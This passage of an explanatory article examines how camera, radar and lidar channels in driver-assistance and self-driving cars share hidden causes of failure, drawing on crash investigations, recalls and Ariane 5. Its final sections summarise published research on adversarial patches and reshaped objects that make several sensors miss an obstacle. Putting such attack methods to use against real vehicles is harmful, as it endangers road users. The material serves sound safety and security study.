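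Cameras and lidar can also complement each other, even in fog. Ding and colleagues point out that fog blurs camera images but weakens lidar returns mainly at long distances, so each sensor keeps some information that the other loses. Their network, which tries to use this remaining information, lost 5.6 points when simulated fog affected both sensors, while BEVFusion lost 9.6. The difference was smaller in snow, where their network lost 11.1 points and BEVFusion lost 12.1.

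The argument is therefore stronger for pairing a radar with a camera or a lidar than for pairing a camera with a lidar. But a car driving towards a radar in a test hall is easy to detect, and receiving its echoes is only the first step in deciding to brake. The radar channel must also distinguish the obstacle's echoes from those of objects beside the road. Cars with both a camera and a radar have still hit stopped vehicles.

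## Why have cars with both camera and radar hit stopped vehicles?

A stopped car usually returns a strong radar echo, but so do the bridges, signs and barriers around it, and radar can't always distinguish an object in the lane from one beside or above it. Many manufacturers therefore program the car to brake for a stationary obstacle only when the camera confirms it. Under that rule, the radar can't serve as a backup for the camera, because the car won't brake for a stopped vehicle that the camera misses, even if the radar detects it.

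### Filtering stationary objects

A radar uses the Doppler shift, the change in a wave's frequency when it reflects off something moving relative to the sensor, to measure how fast an object is approaching. If a car travels at speed *v*, a stationary object at an angle *θ* to its path approaches at *v* cos *θ*. At 75 mph, a stopped car straight ahead approaches at 33.5 metres per second, and a road sign 100 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side approaches only 0.04 metres per second more slowly, so their Doppler shifts are nearly the same. A lorry ahead moving at 55 mph approaches at 20 mph, so its Doppler shift distinguishes it from everything fixed to the ground.

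The radar has to pick out the stopped car by its direction, which older automotive radars measure coarsely. Many don't measure height at all. At 100 metres, a bridge 5 metres above the road is only two or three degrees higher than a car beneath it.

Designers have good reason to require the camera to confirm what the radar detects before the car brakes. In a hypothetical example, a car passes 1,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and its radar wrongly places 1% of them in the lane. If the car braked for every object the radar placed in its lane, it would make ten false stops for every correct one. If it also needed the camera to agree, and the camera wrongly agreed in 1 of every 100 false detections, it would make one false stop for every ten correct ones.

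Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control on Ford's Mustang Mach-E does not slow down for stationary vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Ford defines these as vehicles its sensors have never interpreted as moving, so the system can still respond to a car they detected moving before it stopped. Ford told investigators that it was worried about mistaking signs and bridge supports for vehicles, and about the effect of sudden braking on the traffic behind. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the threshold as 62 mph (100 km/h) in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025).

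Automatic emergency braking is a separate function. According to Ford's manual, it detects moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. It brakes only when the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels. The radar alone can trigger the collision warning, but only for moving objects.

### How confirmation removes redundancy

A rule that requires both sensors to agree is a two-out-of-two vote. Suppose that, at night, a camera misses 10% of stopped cars and a radar misses 1%. The table shows how often the car fails to brake under each rule, using these hypothetical figures.

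| The car brakes when | Misses independent | Camera misses every car that the radar misses |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports the stopped car | 0.1% | 1% |
| Both sensors report it | 10.9% | 10% |

If either sensor can apply the brakes, dependence between their misses makes failures ten times more common. If both must agree, dependence lowers the failure rate slightly, because more of the misses overlap. Under that rule, the car fails about as often as the camera does, however good the radar is.

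The dependence here comes from the decision rule, not from the sensors failing together. For a stopped vehicle, the rule makes the camera and radar a single channel, as in Weast's example of the metal plate. An engineer could find zero correlation between the two sensors' misses, and the car could still fail to respond to one stopped vehicle in ten. For a moving vehicle, the radar may still be a separate channel if its echo alone can trigger braking.

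The rule is visible in the design, so a dependent failure analysis should find it. The analyst has to trace the path from each sensor to the brakes, separately for moving and stationary obstacles, because a diagram that shows a camera and a radar side by side isn't enough to reveal the rule.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

BlueCruise is Ford's system for hands-free motorway driving. It steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In early 2024, two 2022 Mach-Es with BlueCruise switched on hit stationary vehicles, killing three people.

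The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford hit a Honda CR-V in the centre lane at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in a 70 mph zone. The weather was clear, street lamps lit the road, and the view towards the Honda was unobstructed for about 1,300 feet (400 metres). A witness who had just avoided the Honda told investigators that its tail and hazard lights were off, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. The NTSB examined the bulbs and police video and concluded that at least some of the lights were probably on.

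In Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the other Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The spot had little direct light. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

Neither Ford braked or swerved. Emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but the recorders show no request for it. Both cars were also above the speed at which their cruise control is designed to stop responding to stationary vehicles. That explains why the cruise control didn't slow the cars, but it is less certain why the emergency brakes didn't act.

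The module that should have stored what the San Antonio Ford's sensors detected saved nothing from the crash, but the Philadelphia car recorded its last two seconds.

| Time before impact | Detection from combined camera and radar data | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | Moving vehicle, about 5 m to the right | 71 m |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | – |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle | 15 m |
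| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle | 8 m |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The camera system detected no threat at any point and reported no blockage. The NTSB therefore thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar, and that a radar signal may not have been enough for the software to trigger emergency braking. That would be an example of the confirmation rule, but it is the NTSB's interpretation and not recorded data from the car.

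Braking by the radar alone at that moment would have made little difference, because full braking for 0.4 seconds takes less than 9 mph off a car's speed. To stop in time from 71 mph, the Ford needed to start braking nearly 60 metres from the Elantra. The earlier missed detections matter more, but the log doesn't show why they occurred because it has no separate entry for the radar.

The radar may have received an echo that the software discarded, which would be a designed filter. It may have been unable to separate the Elantra from the steel barrier a few feet to its left, which would be a limit of the radar. The Genesis may also have hidden the Elantra from both sensors until shortly before the crash, which would be a common cause. The confidence level doesn't help to choose between these explanations, since it was zero for both the Genesis and the Elantra.

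The camera's failure is a little easier to locate. One second before impact, the camera saved a picture in which the Elantra is visible about 100 feet (30 metres) away, so the failure was probably in how the image was processed.

Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current systems of this kind to have enough confidence to brake at high speed for a stationary vehicle in the dark, with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. The NTSB did not test this claim. It compared the crashes with the tests that safety organisations used when the cars were built. In those tests, cars never approached a stopped vehicle at more than about 50 mph, and the NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities.

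### Causes and responsibility

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers. In San Antonio, the probable cause was the Ford driver's distraction, likely by the navigation display, due to overreliance on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver's intoxication. In Philadelphia, the Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was probably looking at her phone. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run so far above the speed limit. The NTSB did not list the sensors' failure to detect the Elantra among the causes of that crash.

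Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reported for CNN in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. It has also repeatedly said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's finding that the system could not detect the Honda. A car can ignore a stopped vehicle even when every part works, if its designers set the filter and the confidence threshold that way. Under the safety standards, this is a functional insufficiency, and an analysis of faults alone would miss it.

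NHTSA opened its own preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, which covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. By then, NHTSA had reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents, some involving other Ford models with similar systems. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many owners also reported that the cruise control unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so they or the automatic emergency braking had to intervene.

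NHTSA's document says that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at motorway speeds and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions. This is grounds for further investigation but does not establish that the cars are defective. The case seems to have still been open at the end of March 2026, when CBT News's *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight* referred to continuing federal investigations.

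### Earlier Tesla crashes

Teslas with both a camera and a radar had similar crashes years earlier while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In January 2018, in Culver City, California, a Model S hit a stopped fire engine in a motorway lane at about 31 mph, a few seconds after the vehicle it had been following changed lanes. Two months later, in Mountain View, California, a Model X steered out of its lane and hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Emergency braking did not activate in either crash.

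In two other fatal crashes in Florida, at Williston in 2016 and Delray Beach in 2019, Teslas drove into lorries crossing the road. A lorry crossing at right angles barely moves towards or away from the car, so its radar echo has almost the same Doppler shift as a parked lorry's. But Tesla had not designed the systems to respond to crossing traffic, and the NTSB did not establish that a filter for stationary echoes caused these crashes.

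In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control had hit vehicles where emergency crews were working. Most had happened after dark. NHTSA later found that emergency braking had intervened in about half of such crashes, so the sensors sometimes detected the obstacle, but too late. In December 2023, the investigation led to a recall of about two million cars, in which Tesla strengthened the software's checks on the driver. Some of these cars had no radar, because Tesla had begun to drop it in 2021, so the investigation as a whole isn't evidence about combining the two sensors.

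### The driver as a fallback

The driver is another channel, expected to notice a stopped vehicle and brake if the sensors miss it. Ford did not expect the emergency brake to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at more than 70 mph, and had designed the cruise control not to respond. So the driver was practically the only channel left in the two BlueCruise crashes. In its manual, Ford warned drivers to keep watching the road but did not mention that the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed.

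A safety argument might take the rate at which people miss stopped cars when driving themselves and multiply it by the automation's miss rate. Suppose each is 1%. The product is 0.01%, but it is correct only if drivers stay as alert with the automation as without it. If they relax and miss 20% of stopped cars, the true figure is 0.2%, which is 20 times higher. If the manufacturer then reduces the automation's miss rate to 0.1%, and drivers trust it so much that they miss half of all stopped cars, the joint rate is 0.05%. The automation has become ten times better but the combination only four times better. (All these rates are hypothetical.)

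There is good evidence that drivers pay less attention when a system steers and controls the speed. The NTSB cites several studies in which these drivers did more unrelated things and looked away from the road for longer. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that people who can take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

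Reliable automation also makes hazards harder for drivers to notice, for reasons that have little to do with trust. If the car handles nearly every obstacle, the ones that need the driver become very rare, and people are bad at noticing rare things. The NTSB describes one laboratory study in which half of the driving scenes contained a hazard, and viewers could spot 80% of the hazards in less than half a second. In another study, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and after a brief look, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials.

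This shows only that the driver misses more obstacles overall, but the driver and the automation can also miss the same obstacles because some conditions affect both. Darkness makes a stopped car harder for both the camera and the driver to recognise, and a vehicle in front can hide it from both. On an empty motorway at night, drivers don't expect stopped traffic and may feel safe enough to look away, while the car travels fast enough for its filter to apply. Neither investigation measured this correlation, but the conditions were present in both crashes.

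Ford tries to prevent inattention with a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. The system warns drivers who look away from the road for five seconds, but a glance back of only 0.2 seconds resets the timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the display for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, with glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds at the road. The system classified him as attentive. It did the same for the Philadelphia driver, although she was holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tested another Mach-E with a phone in that position, the system recorded that a person looking at the phone was looking at the road.

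Stricter monitoring is possible. Euro NCAP, the European organisation that rates new cars for safety, expects a top-rated system to react when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and to reset the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds, so such a system would probably have warned him about his repeated glances, but it would not have helped the car detect the Honda.

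### Newer radar and stricter rules

Newer "imaging" radars have more antennas and measure direction more finely, including height, so they can often separate a bridge from a car beneath it where an older radar can't. If false alarms become rare enough, a designer can let the radar brake for a stationary obstacle without the camera's agreement, which would make the radar a real second channel for this task. But if the software still waits for the camera, a car with a better radar still won't brake for a stationary obstacle that the camera misses.

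US rules will soon require better performance. Under a standard that NHTSA issued in 2024, new cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and in the dark. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must engage, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow the car. At the time of the NTSB's report, most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply. The standard also includes tests for false braking, such as driving over a steel plate, so a manufacturer can't pass just by making the system more sensitive.

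Braking too late to avoid a crash can still save lives. The NTSB calculates that if a car can just stop in time from 62 mph, the same car traveling at 74 mph and braking from the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. One analysis of US crash data puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

The standard sets braking requirements but lets the manufacturer decide how to use the sensors. A car could pass every test with a camera alone, or with a camera and a radar that must agree before the car brakes. A manufacturer that wants to count the radar as a separate channel for detecting stopped vehicles could repeat the tests with the camera covered to see whether the car still brakes.

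## What do separate channels share upstream?

If a car still brakes with its camera covered, its radar channel can do the task alone, but the two channels may still depend on the same input. For example, both need the car's own speed to work out whether an object is stationary and when to start braking. If both get that speed from the same wheel sensors, one wrong reading can make both brake too late.

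Some shared dependencies act while the car is driving, and an engineer can find them by tracing each channel's cables and data back to their sources. Others arise during development and don't appear in any wiring diagram. For example, two networks may have learned from the same wrong labels.

### Shared parts and data in the car

The table lists what a camera channel and a radar channel might share on the road, with a hypothetical failure for each.

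| Shared by both channels | What might go wrong | Effect on both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | The voltage drops | Both stop working |
| Computer | The processor overheats | Both stop or respond late |
| Clock | Measurements get the wrong time | Both misjudge the distance to the obstacle |
| Calibration | A workshop aligns both sensors to a crooked target | Both place the obstacle too far to one side |
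| Vehicle position | A navigation error shifts the car's estimated position by one lane | Both assign the obstacle to the wrong lane |
| Map | A lane or road edge is missing | Both treat the obstacle as outside the car's path |

A power failure is easy to notice because both channels stop producing output, and a car with a backup supply can then brake. A wrong clock, calibration, position or map is harder to notice because the output of both channels still looks normal. Comparing the camera with the radar doesn't reveal the error, since both give the same wrong answer.

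A missing map feature contributed to a collision on 21 May 2024, when an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions: the pole was within the road's boundaries, the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", and the pole was in the car's intended path with nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

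The map and the damage score were two safeguards against hitting the pole, and both failed. The software must have detected the pole to give it a score, so another sensor might not have helped. Waymo doesn't say why the score was low, so it isn't clear whether the two failures had a common cause. It corrected both the software and the map for all 672 affected cars.

Two later recalls also involved cars that responded wrongly to something they had detected, and redundant sensors can't correct a wrong rule for how to respond. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road.

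### Shared decisions in development

The next table gives hypothetical examples of dependencies that arise before the car is on the road.

| Shared by both channels | What might go wrong | Effect on both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | A function for converting coordinates has a bug | Both put the obstacle in the wrong place |
| Training data and labels | They include no overturned lorries | Neither network learns to detect one |
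| Simulator | Every simulated car is upright and undamaged | Both pass tests that are too easy |
| Requirements | The specification omits loads that hang over the road | Neither team designs for them |

A library does run in the car, but two programs on separate computers can each contain a copy of it, with the same bug.

Several of these dependencies contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The rocket had two inertial reference systems to measure its orientation and movement, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software. In each unit, the software tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed into a whole number, but the result was too large for the space reserved for it, and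 the unit shut down. The standby unit shut down first and the active unit almost immediately afterwards, so the rocket lost all its guidance information.

The designers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, partly to keep the computer's workload down. They thought this variable's value would stay well within the limit. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the units' specification. The calculation wasn't needed after lift-off, but it kept running because of a requirement from earlier Ariane models, where it allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown.

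The specification also required a unit to shut down after any software exception. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributes this rule to a culture of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit with broken hardware is sensible because the other unit probably still works. But if a design error caused the exception, the other unit has the same error and receives nearly the same input, so it will probably fail too.

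Separately written software might have saved the Ariane 5 rocket if the second team had handled the conversion differently. But that team would have followed the same specification, which omitted the rocket's trajectory and included the rule about shutting down.

The tests didn't reveal the error either. Engineers ran many simulations of the complete flight, but they replaced both inertial units with software models. They had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992. The Board concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data to a real unit would have exposed the error.

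### Automatic labelling

A detection network may need millions of labelled examples, and paying people to mark every object is expensive. Developers can have another network label the recordings instead. This network can run on large computers without a time limit and use sensor data from before and after each moment, so it may find objects that a detector in the car would miss. Lidar suits this work because it measures positions directly. It is especially useful for labelling radar data, where people find objects hard to recognise.

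Using one sensor to label training data for another can pass on the first sensor's weaknesses. Suppose a lidar-based labeller misses some black cars because they reflect little laser light. These cars are clearly visible in the camera images, but the labels treat them as background. Training then penalizes the camera network for detecting them, so it learns to ignore such cars. A radar network trained on the same labels may do the same. The camera and radar channels then share a weakness of lidar, even if the vehicles sold to customers have no lidar.

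Suppose the camera and radar channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and a tenth of each channel's misses are obstacles that both learned to ignore from the same labels. Both channels then miss about one obstacle in 10,000, which is 100 times more than if they failed independently. The failure correlation is about 0.1, even though the sensors work on different physical principles and nine-tenths of each channel's misses are unrelated to the labels.

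Random labelling errors do less damage than systematic ones because they have no pattern for a network to learn. A network can easily learn an error that recurs with every black car, and collecting more recordings doesn't remove the error if the same labeller processes them.

If the same labeller also labels the test data, the black cars have no labels there either, so the test records no miss when both channels fail to detect one. If the camera channel detects a black car, the test counts the detection as a false alarm.

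Automatic labels may still be more accurate than human ones, and people have blind spots too. A developer can keep most of the benefit of automatic labels by using a different labelling method for each of the two channels. The test set needs the most care. For example, people can label a random sample of it from the camera images without seeing the automatic labels, which might influence them.

### Dependent failure analysis in practice

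Engineers use a dependent failure analysis to look for shared causes like these. Schmid's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262*, describes the usual steps. Engineers first work out which parts must fail independently, often with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of faults that would make the system fail. They then list the coupling factors, which are shared properties or influences that can expose several channels to one cause. They assess the risk from each factor and decide on a countermeasure, then document and review the analysis.

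Most published methods use checklists. ISO 26262 requires the analysis to consider random hardware faults, ageing, the environment, shared external resources, and mistakes in development, manufacturing, installation and repair. A general checklist can miss causes specific to a new design, so Schmid combines the checklist with a model of how the channels exchange information and a company-wide database of causes found in earlier projects.

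Two safety managers tried his method on the function that makes an automated car follow its planned path. The car had a main channel and a fallback channel. They ruled out a code-generation tool as a possible common cause of failure because only the main channel used it. But both channels received the same speed signal, and an error in it could shut both down. The remedy was to have the fallback channel calculate the speed from its own measurements.

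This remedy relies on the fallback's speed being independent and accurate enough, so the analysis records that as an assumption. The two managers considered it essential to recheck such assumptions whenever the design changes, because in their experience changes introduce common causes that nobody notices.

The same method applies to a shared clock. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and needs 60 metres to stop. The car keeps moving while its software processes a measurement, so the software subtracts the distance travelled since the measurement's timestamp from the measured distance. Suppose also that one clock timestamps both the camera and radar measurements, and that it runs 0.1 seconds ahead of the car's main computer. Each measurement then appears 0.1 seconds newer than it is, and the software subtracts 3 metres too little.

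When the stopped vehicle is 57 metres away, both channels calculate 60 metres. Because they agree and the distance is plausible, comparing them reveals no error. The car starts to brake 3 metres too late and hits the vehicle at about 24 km/h. If only the radar's timestamps had been wrong, the two channels would have disagreed by 3 metres, which a comparison could detect.

The analyst can try to remove this dependency by giving each sensor its own clock. But the car has to synchronise the clocks to compare the sensors' measurements, and a fault in the synchronisation could affect both sensors.

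Detecting the error may be easier. The main computer can compare the sensors' clock with its own. It can also look for a distance error that changes with speed. When the car slows from 30 to 10 metres per second, the error shrinks from 3 metres to 1 metre, so a road sign seems to move 2 metres towards the car. The software can check for this shift in ordinary traffic, before an emergency.

Very small clock errors may be negligible. An error of one millisecond changes the calculated distance by only 3 centimetres at this speed. To accept the shared clock on these grounds, the analyst also has to show that the car would detect any larger error.

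Shared labels are easier to overlook than a shared clock, because a network that has learned to ignore black cars isn't faulty under the standard's definition. The extended analysis that Sari and Reuss propose could include shared labels. The analyst would then have to trace the sources of each network's training and test labels, as well as the sources of its signals in the car.

### One software version in every car

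Cars in a fleet can also fail from a single cause. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could incorrectly predict how a vehicle in this position would move. Both cars ran that software, so the second was likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

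Seven Waymo cars drove between cones into motorway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Five had driven past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and says that the software failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

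Dependence between cars doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes more of them happen at once. This matters if the cars share a fallback that can handle only a few failures at a time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

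Cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars shows why the remote staff were overwhelmed. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten cars need help at once, and 25 remote workers can handle them all more than 99.99% of the time. If a power cut makes a fifth of the cars request help at once, those 25 workers have 200 requests to handle. At one minute per request, the last car gets its answer after eight minutes, or longer if more requests arrive in the meantime.

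Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. He adds that remote help would have been impossible if the power cut had also disabled all wireless communications. Missy Cummings calls for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup for catastrophic failures, in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff could clear a backlog of requests but couldn't help cars without a wireless connection.

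## Can one attack defeat several channels?

The shared causes described so far arise by accident, but an attacker can also create one on purpose, for example by placing on the road an object that neither the camera channel nor the lidar channel reports.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network gets it wrong. Changes to a photograph's pixels can be enough, even when they are too small for a person to notice. An attacker at the roadside can't edit a car's camera images, so the change has to be physical, such as a printed pattern or an unusual shape. An adversarial example transfers if it also misleads a network other than the one its maker used. As *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) explains, this lets an attacker develop an example on a substitute network and then use it against one they have never seen.

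### Why adversarial examples transfer

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and his colleagues reported that images of handwritten digits altered to mislead one network often misled others too, including networks trained on a different half of the data.

One explanation is that separately trained networks learn similar boundaries between their possible answers. Suppose two detectors, A and B, each score an image and report an obstacle if the score is high enough. Adding a small change *δ* to the image changes A's score by about **w**_A · *δ*, where the vector **w**_A measures how strongly the score depends on each pixel. For a given size, the change that lowers A's score the most points in the opposite direction to **w**_A. If **w**_B has the same length as **w**_A and lies at an angle *φ* to it, this change lowers B's score by cos *φ* times as much, or half as much at 60°. The more closely the boundaries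 align, the smaller the angle and the better the attack transfers.

The same calculation shows why random noise does so little harm. In an image with a million pixel values, a random change typically has about a thousandth of the effect of the most damaging change of the same size.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2019. They argued that images contain patterns that help predict the right answer but can be reversed by a tiny change. Separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns because those patterns are useful. To test this, the researchers altered images until a network gave a wrong answer, labelled each image with that answer, and trained a new network on these images alone. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The alterations must therefore have contained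 real information about the categories. The two explanations are compatible, since learning the same patterns would give networks similar boundaries.

### Transfer between detectors

*AdvSerial* (2026) tested adversarial patches, patterns an attacker can print, on several pedestrian detectors. The YOLO detectors find all objects in a single pass, Faster R-CNN first picks out promising regions and then classifies them, and D-DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

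| Detector the patch was designed for | Detector attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-v5 | YOLO-v2 | 87% |
| YOLO versions | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO versions | D-DETR | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO versions | 74–75% |

Patches transferred best within the YOLO family. *SwitchPatch* (2025) found a similar pattern. In one scenario, an attack on YOLOv3 succeeded 50% of the time against YOLOv5 and 26% against EfficientDet, which has a different design. Among the seven detectors of AI-generated images in *RAID* (2025), attacks also generally transferred better within an architecture family. In Nagao and Machida's results, accidental errors were also far more dependent between two YOLO versions than between detectors of different designs.

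A different architecture therefore seems to help, but a low transfer rate shows only that one attack failed, and a better attack may succeed against the same two detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions.

Transfer also differs from failure correlation because it depends on which detector the attack was designed for. Many of the patches designed for YOLO failed against D-DETR, but patches designed for D-DETR worked against YOLO about three times in four. A developer who uses both detectors has to plan for the direction in which attacks transfer more often.

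### One object for two sensors

A printed pattern that misleads a camera network has almost no effect on a lidar, which measures positions. An object's shape affects both sensors, because it determines where the laser pulses reflect and how the object's outline and shading appear in the camera image.

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors with one everyday object. They had a computer adjust the object's shape until neither the camera network nor the lidar network reported it. They targeted two camera networks and two lidar networks from the open-source driving systems Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, so there were four possible camera-lidar pairs. (This group is different from the one that compared camera and lidar networks on nuScenes.)

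The researchers digitally inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car. Every pair of networks detected the normal objects in every scene. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the altered object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it. The attack succeeded in all 100 scenes with the traffic cone and the bench, and in 91 to 97 with the toy car, depending on the pair. When the researchers instead reshaped the cone at random by a similar amount, both networks missed it in only 8% of scenes.

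Toy cars designed to attack one pair of networks also worked against the other pairs about 75% of the time. But the pairs overlap, so in eight of the 12 possible transfers the toy car had already been designed against one of the two networks. The rate could be lower when both networks are new.

The evidence from physical tests is more limited.

| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
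| Full-size cube, lidar on a real car | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, real camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a driving simulator at 30 km/h | No collision in 100 runs | Collision in all 100 runs |

The full-size test used only a lidar, because the researchers lost access to the car before they could test the camera. They tested both sensors together in a laboratory, with a cone about a seventh of the real size and at a distance equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres. A car would need to detect the cone from much further away. They didn't test the attack on a network that fuses data from the two sensors, or on a system with radar.

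### Adding a radar

Adding a third sensor can defeat an attack designed for two. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, tested an earlier camera-lidar attack on recorded scenes with a simulated radar. The camera detected the target vehicle only 1% of the time and the lidar 51%, but the radar always detected it, so a system that accepted a detection from any sensor never missed it.

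They then designed an attack on all three sensors and tested it by driving a real car towards another vehicle. Without the attack, the lidar detected the other vehicle in 97% of frames, the camera in 99% and the radar in all of them. Under attack, these rates fell to 4%, 7% and zero, and in 90% of frames no sensor detected the vehicle. The radar software had no neural network to mislead, so the attack weakened the radar echo until it fell below the detection threshold.

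The attack worked less well at close range. No sensor detected the vehicle from more than 15 metres away, but at 5 to 10 metres at least one did in 24% of frames. The researchers fed the detections into Apollo's planning software. Without the attack, the software planned to stop 8 metres short of the vehicle, but with it the planned path ended in a collision in both test scenes. The software did not drive the real car, and the highest test speed was 20 mph.

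### Attacking a fused network through one sensor

When a single network combines data from two sensors, an attacker may need to mislead only one of them. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on six networks that fuse camera and lidar data. The attacks changed only the camera images. A patch on the target object lowered the networks' average confidence in that object from 0.73 to 0.16, although the lidar data still showed it correctly.

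A patch on the road was less effective. It reduced the mAP of two versions of BEVFusion, from 0.82 to 0.35 in one and from 0.89 to 0.55 in the other, but had almost no effect on the other four networks. In those four, the areas most sensitive to an attack were mainly the objects themselves.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much an attack on each sensor could change a system's output. For BEVFusion, lidar accounted for 81% of the effect and the camera for 19%. Yet Cheng and colleagues disrupted BEVFusion through the camera alone. A sensor's average importance is therefore a poor guide to whether an attacker can exploit it. In a system that combined the outputs of three separate detectors, the shares were much more even, at 37% for lidar, 35% for camera and 28% for radar.

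An attack can also come through the lidar. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) shows that an attacker with no knowledge of the software misled five camera-lidar models by adding a few dozen false lidar points.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed recorded camera and radar data, one sensor at a time. Disturbing the camera severely degraded the five fused models they tested, while disturbing the radar had much smaller effects. Most of the camera disturbances were forms of blur rather than patterns designed for a particular network, so a determined attacker might do more damage.

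### Random inputs and chosen inputs

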